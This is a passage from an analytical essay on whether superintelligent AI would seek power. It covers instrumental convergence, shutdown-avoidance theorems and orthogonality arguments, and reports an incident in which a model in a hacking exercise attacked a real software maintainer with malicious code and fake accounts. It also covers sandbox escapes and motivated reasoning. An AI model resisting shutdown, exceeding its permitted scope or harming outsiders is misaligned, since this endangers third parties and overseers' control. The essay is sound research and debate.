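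Heylighen is also too optimistic about the training data. He thinks the texts are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or for overthrowing an elected government, but novels, histories and court records contain many. A model that learns to predict human writing learns about both treachery and the norms against it. Which guides its behaviour depends on how developers train it afterwards.

Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves independently of people. Selection would then favour the agents that made the most copies, and these agents might compete with humans for electricity.

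### Power as a means

A machine might seek power without having any urge to. Bostrom dislikes the term "AI drives" for this reason, and he gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to file one, but most people do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want.

The term comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes the opening of his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which describes a robot that only plays chess. Omohundro argues that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Its programmers need not have built in any of these behaviors, because the robot can't win games while it is off and wins more of them with more computers.

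Even a modest goal can lead a machine to seek more resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, then check again in case it had made a mistake. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would keep checking as long as it had no better use for the resources. Bostrom acknowledges that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for a machine with poor technology.

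In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used a similar argument against LeCun and Zador, in an exchange that appears in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on its way to the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button, however small the risk of being switched off.

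Suppose, using invented numbers, that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and that the human has a 5 per cent chance of stopping it. Ignoring the human is then worth 0.95 on average, while pressing the button, which removes that chance, is worth 1. The robot would therefore prefer to press the button, even if it doesn't hate anyone or fear death.

LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very stupid designers would leave out safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 for harming a human reduces the value of pressing the button to 0.9, so the robot leaves the human alone. But if the chance of being stopped rises to 20 per cent, leaving the human alone is worth 0.8, so the robot presses the button. A penalty above 1 would prevent this whatever the risk, as long as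 the designers had thought of everything that counts as harm.

Zador objected that killing people is rarely the best solution, since they might retaliate. He said an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. If such a robot were powerful enough, it would dominate people just as the kind guardian does.

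The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the dispute came down to whether people could give machines the right goals. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1 per cent risk to humanity's survival. LeCun could well be right about safeguards, but he was now predicting that engineers would remove a reason for seeking power that the machine would otherwise have, rather than relying on its lack of an evolved urge to dominate.

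### A theorem about keeping options open

Russell's robot has one goal in one invented world, so it can't show what machines with other goals would do. In 2021, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad explains their theorem and disputes what people infer from it.

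Suppose, for example, that a machine will finish in one of four states. If it lets people shut it down, it finishes in the state Off. If it stays on, it can choose between states A, B and C. Only the final state earns a reward, and the rewards are set by a random draw that treats all four states alike. Off has a one in four chance of being the best state, so staying on is optimal in three cases out of four.

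Swapping the rewards around gives the same answer. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Off gets the 9 in six of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. If staying on led to 99 states instead of three, it would be optimal in 99 cases out of 100.

Turner and colleagues define power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the rewards it might have. For a state *s*, the definition is

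power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent gets from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and γ is the agent's discount factor. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only future rewards, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent discounts those rewards very little. In the small case, suppose each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 and the machine stays in its final state forever. Its power is 3/4 while it can still choose between A, B and C, and 1/2 once it is off.

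The theorem covers many such environments. If the futures an agent can reach from one state include a copy of those it can reach from another, possibly with the states relabelled, the first state gives it at least as much power under most rewards. "Most" means that the first state gives more power under at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards among states as the second does. A related result shows that, under similar conditions, moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be optimal. Avoiding shutdown therefore tends to be optimal, because models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave.

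These results assume a finite number of states, rewards that depend on the state and add up over time, and an agent that always acts optimally. They also give equal weight to every way of swapping the rewards among states. This last assumption matters most, because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Engineers who succeed in giving Off the highest reward have built a machine that shuts down when asked, and the theorem implies nothing about how often they will succeed.

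Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. As Clark describes it, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many agents that do not choose optimally. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument brings training into the theory, but it concerns a set of possible goals and does not measure the goals that real systems acquire.

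### From useful to catastrophic

The theorem is part of a longer argument that AI will disempower humanity. Thorstad takes his version from Carlsmith, who argues that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
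4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

People often defend premises 3 and 4 by saying that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent can fail to pursue something useful to it, or can pursue it without going to catastrophic lengths. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he is glad to receive a monthly salary. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

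The bank example works because Thorstad has scruples. Someone who cared only about money would rob the bank if it was safe to, so anyone arguing for catastrophe needs a reason to expect machines whose scruples are missing or too weak. Ordinary misalignment isn't enough, since a machine that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but very unlikely to take over the world to promote it. For a catastrophe, the machine would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care so much about something else that it would accept their disempowerment to get it.

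AI systems have learned wrong goals. One agent, rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Thorstad points out that these were simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. This gives some reason to expect fewer crude errors, but a machine that can explain what is wrong with a goal may still pursue it, as the amoralist does.

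Thorstad's standard is also stricter than the one for domination, since rule by a kind guardian might not be a catastrophe.

His first objection to Turner and colleagues is that their theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about disempowering anyone. They conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. By power they mean a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that for a benign goal such as saving the whales.

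Thorstad also considers replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. In the small case above, suppose that Off becomes ten dream states in which the machine counts sheep in slightly different ways. If each of the 13 final states is equally likely to be best, entering Dreamland is optimal in ten cases out of 13. Either designers can make machines safe by adding dream states, so the danger is easy to fix, or a sensible machine would see that the dreams are much alike, so counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

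A defender could answer that staying on does lead to more outcomes worth caring about, because a machine can do many more things while running than after being shut down. This is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about what machines will care about rather than on the mathematics.

Finally, Thorstad argues that swapping an agent's rewards tells us little about the agent. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the options, most swaps would favour a crime. But his values are not a matter of luck, and having more crimes available doesn't make him more likely to commit one. A superintelligence trained on reasonably good data might likewise be in little danger of acquiring swapped values.

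This seems right as a criticism of the theorem. But human nature and upbringing made Thorstad's values likely. Neither the theorem nor the objection can settle whether training makes such values likely in a machine, even when power would be very useful to it.

### Biases, not guarantees

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. As Clark reports, Gallow found that such an agent is biased towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later. Neither bias guarantees what the agent will do, and their strength depends on how the desires are randomly chosen. Gallow did not find a similar bias towards survival, and concluded that people should not consider it more likely than not that the agent will choose what promotes its survival. The bias towards keeping options open may not favour taking over.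 Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans could close off options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Clark defends the standard view without relying on randomly drawn goals. For any goal that takes time to achieve, switching the agent off too early makes success less likely. An agent that is settled on such a goal therefore has some reason to avoid being switched off, other things being equal. This answers the complaint about random desires, but it doesn't show whether the reason is strong enough to outweigh others. Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

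In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney examines how much truth there is in the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. He models an agent that maximises expected value and has random goals, assuming only that these goals favour no outcome in advance, rule nothing out and are not indifferent between all outcomes. He defines one position as more powerful than another if it offers all the same gambles and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and is practically certain to do so if the extra gambles extend its choices in every direction.

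Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. An example with four possible outcomes illustrates his proof. An agent can either veto one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

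| Agent's goals | Expected value of vetoing | Expected value of boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent wants the power to prevent the one bad outcome if it is easy to please, or to promote the one good outcome if it is hard to please. Predicting which option a machine would choose requires knowing something about its goals.

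The uncertainty shrinks when absolute power is available. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would get whatever it most wanted, so it would not prefer any other position. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be almost as tempting, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to try for it.

Suppose that absolute power is worth 1 to a machine and that a failed attempt to seize it is worth 0. A machine that expects 0.9 if it leaves people in charge will try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent, while one that expects 0.2 will try at anything above 20 per cent. Tarsney adds that his results would predict little about AI systems in a world like the present one, where many powerful agents check one another and trying to take over is risky. A superintelligence with no serious rivals would face less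 risk.

Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept anyone else's choice of toppings. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. But this requires them all to defer to one another. If a superintelligence and the people around it wanted different things and neither would give way, it could gain power only by reducing theirs.

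### What an unproved danger leaves open

Tarsney observes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly show a lack of support for the claim that machines will seek power, and that neither claims to have a comprehensive argument that they won't. Even if the claim lacks support, machines may still seek power.

The gap also affects how much proof anyone needs. Thorstad thinks governments' unprecedented concern about existential risk from AI should rest on an equally strong argument. Tarsney says a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. Both can be right, because a danger can be serious enough to act on long before anyone has shown it is likely.

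People who expect no danger have to show more than that a superintelligence lacks an evolved urge to dominate. They also have to show that whatever it values will outweigh the usefulness of power when it has a good chance of getting it. Pinker expects developers to test AI systems before relying on them, LeCun expects them to build in safeguards, and Heylighen expects language models to absorb decent values from human writing. These predictions about how people will make AI systems could turn out to be true, but they could also be wrong even if the systems have no evolved urge to dominate.

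## Why sceptics distrust proofs of safety from first principles

A proof that no superintelligence could want to dominate people would hold even if Pinker, LeCun and Heylighen were wrong about how developers will build AI. But one workable design with a harmful goal would refute the proof.

### One counterexample is enough

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tries to show that such designs exist. He defends a restricted orthogonality thesis, with exceptions much like Bostrom's for goals that are too complex to handle or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. In a forum draft of the paper, he says he wants people who assume that a clever AI would work out the right morality to give positive arguments for that assumption.

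One argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that takes the actions that will earn it the most reward. The mathematics is the same whatever earns the reward, so AIXI could pursue paperclips, human welfare or conquest. But AIXI can't exist, because no computer could carry out its calculations.

Armstrong then imagines an agent that has AIXI's impossible resources and wants paperclips. The agent tries to design a machine that would share its goal and could exist in our universe. If it succeeds, a paperclip-maximising superintelligence is physically possible. The designer can be imaginary because a design can be workable even if nobody ever finds it.

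The thought experiment is meant to show how much someone has to believe to claim that the designer would fail, though it doesn't prove that the designer would succeed. They have to believe that no efficient machine could exist for some goal, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one, and that no training or evolution could ever produce one. Because Armstrong counts a rich and determined human society as an agent, they also have to believe that no such society could pursue the goal effectively. This is very hard to believe if the goal is domination, because Spain pursued it quite effectively in Peru.

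An oracle, in Armstrong's sense, is a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect one to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that produced the most paperclips, so the combined system would be a superintelligence with that goal. A wise oracle might refuse to help, but an optimist who relies on this has to show that nobody could build an oracle that answers everyone.

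Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines people could build, not to have proved it. He thinks its main use for AI designers is as a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

Yudkowsky claims in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no argument, however good, would convince every possible mind. If he is right, a superintelligence might reject even a sound argument for leaving people free.

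Yudkowsky argues that whether an argument is compelling depends on the mind that hears it, and he gives two reasons. The first is the number of possible minds. A description a trillion bits long can take 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> forms, so a claim about all minds of that size has an enormous number of chances to be false. The second is physical. Suppose a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. Engineers could build an almost identical mind with an extra part, which Yudkowsky pictures as a little grey man under a trapdoor, that changes the output to −3 volts at that moment, and no law of physics would prevent the part from working.

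The counting argument is weak by itself. A commenter on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference page, compares it to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are infinitely many whole numbers. A theorem shows that none has two. The grey man argument has a similar problem, since the grey man could just as easily make a mind reject 2 + 2 = 4. Such a mind is possible, but it would plan badly and might never become a superintelligence.

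Arbital makes the good point that a strange goal need not do the same damage as a false belief. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, they would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would still do science and remember to eat. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problem and could solve it just as well.

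Christiano, commenting on the same page, thinks the case is less certain than its supporters believe. Arguments about agents with unlimited computing power are weak evidence of how efficient a real agent could be. Holding on to a chosen goal might take constant effort, for example to stop internal processes that merely spread themselves. But he warns that most plausible exceptions to orthogonality would be bad news, because human values seem more likely than paperclips to be a goal that a powerful machine can't pursue efficiently.

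### Possible minds and likely minds

A defender can accept that dangerous superintelligences are possible and still doubt that training would produce one. The April 2026 forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, for example, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist among all possible minds, but denies that one is a likely result of realistic training, self-modification and competition.

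An older essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but a puff of wind will eventually knock it over. In the same way, AIs that stopped wasting effort on paperclips would eventually displace those that kept making them.

According to the 2026 essay, a machine that valued paperclips would waste effort because "paperclip" is a human concept for a piece of bent wire. The machine would have to keep translating the concept into new terms as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, while competing with rivals that valued intelligence and power for their own sake. The essay predicts that those rivals would win.

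How much a handicap matters depends on its size and the length of the race. Christiano considers two projects competing to take over the world, whose productivity typically varies by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap would still win about 48 per cent of the time. The handicap would matter more in a longer contest, because luck would average out. Another commenter doubts that competition favours intelligence at all, since ants thrive with little of it. Huge numbers of simple programs that copied themselves quickly might likewise defeat a few brilliant ones.

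Even if the essay is right, it should not reassure anyone worried about domination. It says the winning machines might be completely indifferent to human survival. A machine that values power for its own sake also has more reason to dominate people than one whose only goal is to make paperclips.

The distinction between possible and likely minds also counts against pessimists who conclude from the orthogonality thesis alone that AI systems will *probably* have harmful goals.

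### What training has to supply

Reasoning about minds in general can't establish which goals a particular system will have, because those also depend on how people build and train it. The premise that applies a general truth about minds to a particular system is therefore empirical, even when the general truth is a priori.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe a filter that checks each of a model's outputs with a judging program and replaces any that the judge rejects with an approved one. If the model and the judge always finish running, every output will satisfy the judge. But they point out that someone could use the same procedure to guarantee bad outputs. The facts about computation are the same in both cases, so whether the outputs are good or bad depends on the builder's choice of judge.

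Defenders can fairly reply that an empirical premise may be very secure. Our knowledge of gravity is empirical, and engineers rely on it when they design bridges. But the linking premises in this debate have much less support, because they concern systems far more capable than any that people have studied, and a pattern in weaker systems may not continue. The selection essay at least names observations that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes.

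### Goals that improve too late

Several of the reassuring arguments are about where a superintelligence's goals will end up, but not how long they will take to get there. If a superintelligence has already taken control and has a 2 per cent chance each year of reasoning its way to a benign goal, it will almost certainly do so eventually. But the chance that it hasn't done so after ten years is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82 per cent, and the average wait is 50 years. It could kill everyone before its goals change.

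The defenders' best reply is that a superintelligence might think so fast that its goals would improve before it could do much harm. That is possible, but fast thinking would also speed up its plans for taking control. Defenders have to show that its goals would improve before it became able to take over, and that doesn't follow from a general truth about morality or cooperation.

The selection essay accepts that timing is the most serious problem for its view. A machine with a crude goal might need to win only once, because it could then suppress every rival. The essay replies that the machine would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, so it would remain under pressure to become more intelligent. This seems right, but people would already be living under the machine's control.

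The essay also suggests that most near-term danger comes from systems that don't reflect on their goals but have access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and money. An argument about what a fully reflective mind would want doesn't apply to these systems.

Pessimists also have to consider timing. If a system would seek power only after years of reflection, people might notice the change and correct it first.

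### The chance that the argument is wrong

An argument can also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this when judging the risk of a catastrophe. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true. A safety argument gives only the first of these probabilities, P(*X* | *A*). Even if it concludes that the catastrophe is impossible, it has shown only that P(*X* | *A*) is zero.

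Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that an argument rules out domination, and thinks that domination has a 10 per cent chance if the argument fails. The remaining risk is

0 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

or 2 per cent. The argument has made a big difference, since the risk would be 10 per cent without it, but 2 per cent is still a large risk of permanently losing control of the future. Other starting figures give different results:

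| Confidence in the argument | Risk if it fails | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |

Most of the arguments in this debate deserve less than 80 per cent confidence. Being 80 per cent sure of a five-step argument requires being about 96 per cent sure of each step, assuming the earlier steps are true.

Ord and colleagues show that serious errors occur even in careful physics. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. Officials reassured them partly by pointing out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. Nobody would be around to observe a destroyed planet, so people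 would find that their own planet had survived even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held up even though the original reasoning was flawed.

Lord Kelvin calculated from the physics of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. He didn't know that radioactive decay produces heat, because nobody had discovered it yet. Someone reasoning about superintelligence from first principles could be missing something equally important.

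One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that the pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar worry about letting tiny probabilities of enormous disasters govern decisions, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

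A better defence is to offer several arguments. If two independent arguments each have an 80 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is only 4 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent when both fail, the remaining risk falls to 0.4 per cent. But some of the reassuring arguments share a weakness. The arguments from moral truth and from empathy, for example, are likely to fail together, because both are undermined if a machine can represent something accurately without caring about it.

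The formula applies equally to arguments for doom. If someone is 80 per cent sure of an argument that domination is certain, and would otherwise put the risk at 10 per cent, their overall estimate of the risk should be 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of a better outcome.

### Limits that do bind every machine

Sceptics of these arguments shouldn't distrust all reasoning from first principles. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) names two things he thinks no machine will ever do, however intelligent it is: break the laws of physics, or compute something that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) could not.

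The best-known limit on Turing machines is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. A modern version of his proof is short:

1. Suppose there is a program *H* that can always tell whether any program will stop on any input.
2. Write a program *D* that takes the text of a program and asks *H* whether that program would stop if given its own text. If *H* answers yes, *D* runs forever. If *H* answers no, *D* stops.
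3. Give *D* its own text. If *H* answers that *D* will stop, *D* runs forever, and if *H* answers that it won't, *D* stops.
4. *H* is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

A superintelligence that runs on a computer could not be *H* either, because the proof doesn't depend on how clever *H* is.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what programs compute. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose a test could tell whether any program would ever print an insult. To find out whether some program *X* stops, one could apply the test to a new program that runs *X* without printing anything and then, if *X* stops, prints an insult. The new program prints an insult only if *X* stops, so the test would solve the halting problem.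 That is impossible, so no such test can exist.

The theorem covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of the text, such as whether a program is under a thousand lines long. Fox also argues that it doesn't automatically cover traits such as being moral, so a general test for those might still be possible.

Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for *every* program, but people can still prove things about particular ones. For instance, a program that starts at 0, adds 2 at each step and prints the result will never print an odd number, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number always gives another even number. This proof covers infinitely many steps without running the program. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π<sub>1</sub>, Provability Is Σ<sub>1</sub>*, describe the general method, in which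 engineers look for a property that holds at the start, that no step can destroy, and that rules out the unwanted behaviour. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could check every state a program can reach. But Kang and Kim point out that a machine with *n* bits of memory has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, which is far too many to check for any ordinary computer. So engineers need a proof that doesn't require checking each state individually.

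These results deserve far more confidence than the reassuring arguments because they use exact definitions and anyone can check every step. "Program" and "stop" mean the same thing throughout Turing's proof, but the argument from moral truth relies on two senses of "know", and Pearce's argument depends on what counts as "understanding" pain.

Even an exact result needs a premise linking it to the world. Fox's second limit relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical process can. Nobody has proved it, but it fits everything known about physics. Turner's theorem about power is also exact, and the dispute is about whether its assumptions fit the AI systems people will build.

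Kang and Kim list four assumptions behind a proof that a program is safe. The proof checker must work properly, and the mathematical theory behind the proof must be consistent. The formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by the word, and the mathematical model must match the system that people actually use. The first assumption can fail even in a respected tool. In 2026, developers of the proof checker Lean fixed several bugs that could have let it accept false proofs. AI systems had helped find the bugs.

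Safety from domination would be especially hard to define. Kang and Kim's method rules out violations that happen at a definite point while a program is running, such as an attempt to send data outside a closed network. Such proofs could remove some of the ways an AI might take control. But a guardian that nobody can remove dominates people through what it *could* do, and it might rule for centuries without committing a violation of this kind.

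## What experiments and observations show about intelligence and goals

Nobody can test an argument about superintelligence on a superintelligence. But most of the reassuring arguments describe a mechanism, and a mechanism that follows from what intelligence or morality is like should already have some effect in systems that are merely very capable. Five predictions follow:

1. Moral judgement and conduct go together. If judging an act to be wrong brings a motive not to do it, models should seldom do what they call wrong.
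2. More capable models behave better, whatever their training, because intelligence brings good goals.
3. Bad goals are hard to train into a capable model, or they damage its abilities.
4. More capable agents cooperate more and betray one another less.
5. A machine with no evolved drives doesn't harm outsiders or resist being switched off unless someone tells it to.

The instrumental convergence thesis predicts the opposite of the last one, unless something else the machine cares about outweighs the benefit.

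A defender of the argument can say that the mechanism works only above some level of intelligence that no present system has reached. In that case, the behaviour of today's models, good or bad, is not evidence for or against the argument.

### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found evidence on moral judgement and conduct by accident in July 2026, while running a hacking exercise on a simulated network with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real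 software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted.

In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a character invented for the exercise, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this by replaying the situation with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers inserted up to 16 statements into the summary from just before the harmful step, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

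With about four of the statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but it attacked as often as before. With all 16, it attacked in all 25 runs. Adding a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack reduced this to three runs out of 25.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. How far the models' answers and conduct differed depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models.

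A moral internalist can reply that the model never made a sincere moral judgement while it was working. This reply has some support, since the reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. The other runs contained no judgement that could supply a motive. But if the reply is right, internalism protects people only from machines that consider whether they are doing wrong, and nothing in the argument from moral truth ensures that a machine will consider this.

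When Mythos 5 did consider whether its target was real, it tended to make convenient mistakes. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad reasons that models gave when asked about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Some answers cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial, although it was 2026. Mythos 5 gave such reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task. Here a more capable model reached more false conclusions, on a question where the truth would have hindered its task, though Häggström may still be right to expect that greater intelligence makes false conclusions less likely on the whole.

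People show a milder gap between moral judgement and behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed American academics about their opinions and habits. About 60 per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and the difference from the other professors was not statistically significant. Many of the ethicists presumably felt some reluctance, so they were not amoralists, but their judgements had little visible effect on what they ate.

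### Whether more capable models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could gain an advantage by attacking someone outside the exercise. They tested eight models and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
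|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
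| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

Contrary to the prediction, OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable. A likely cause, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, is that a model that holds back only because an attack looks too difficult will attack more often as its skill improves, even if its goals stay the same. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning described the results as fabricated. It may have treated the attacks as harmless, although its instructions still prohibited attacking the target.

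Anthropic's models first became worse and then much better. The improvement did not come from a loss of skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model met or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's own tests of hacking ability. (Anthropic nonetheless raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents.)

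The next model, Mythos 5.2, continued the pattern. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, judged it a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, in a summary published on the model's release. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it finds more software flaws and is less likely to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer meant to contain it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5.

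Mythos 5.2's good conduct doesn't show that intelligence makes models behave well. Conduct got worse between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, then much better between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but capability rose both times, so it can't by itself explain the changes. The obvious alternative explanation is training, though newer models may also be recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains the improvement.

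Among people, intelligence barely predicts callousness. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, combined many earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. On that figure, someone whose intelligence is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score only 0.07 of a standard deviation lower for psychopathy. More intelligent people tended to score slightly lower on emotional coldness but slightly higher on charm and manipulation. This evidence covers a narrow range of ability in one species. Still, if intelligence reliably produced concern for others, highly intelligent people should show visibly more of it than people of average intelligence.

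### Models that suspect a test

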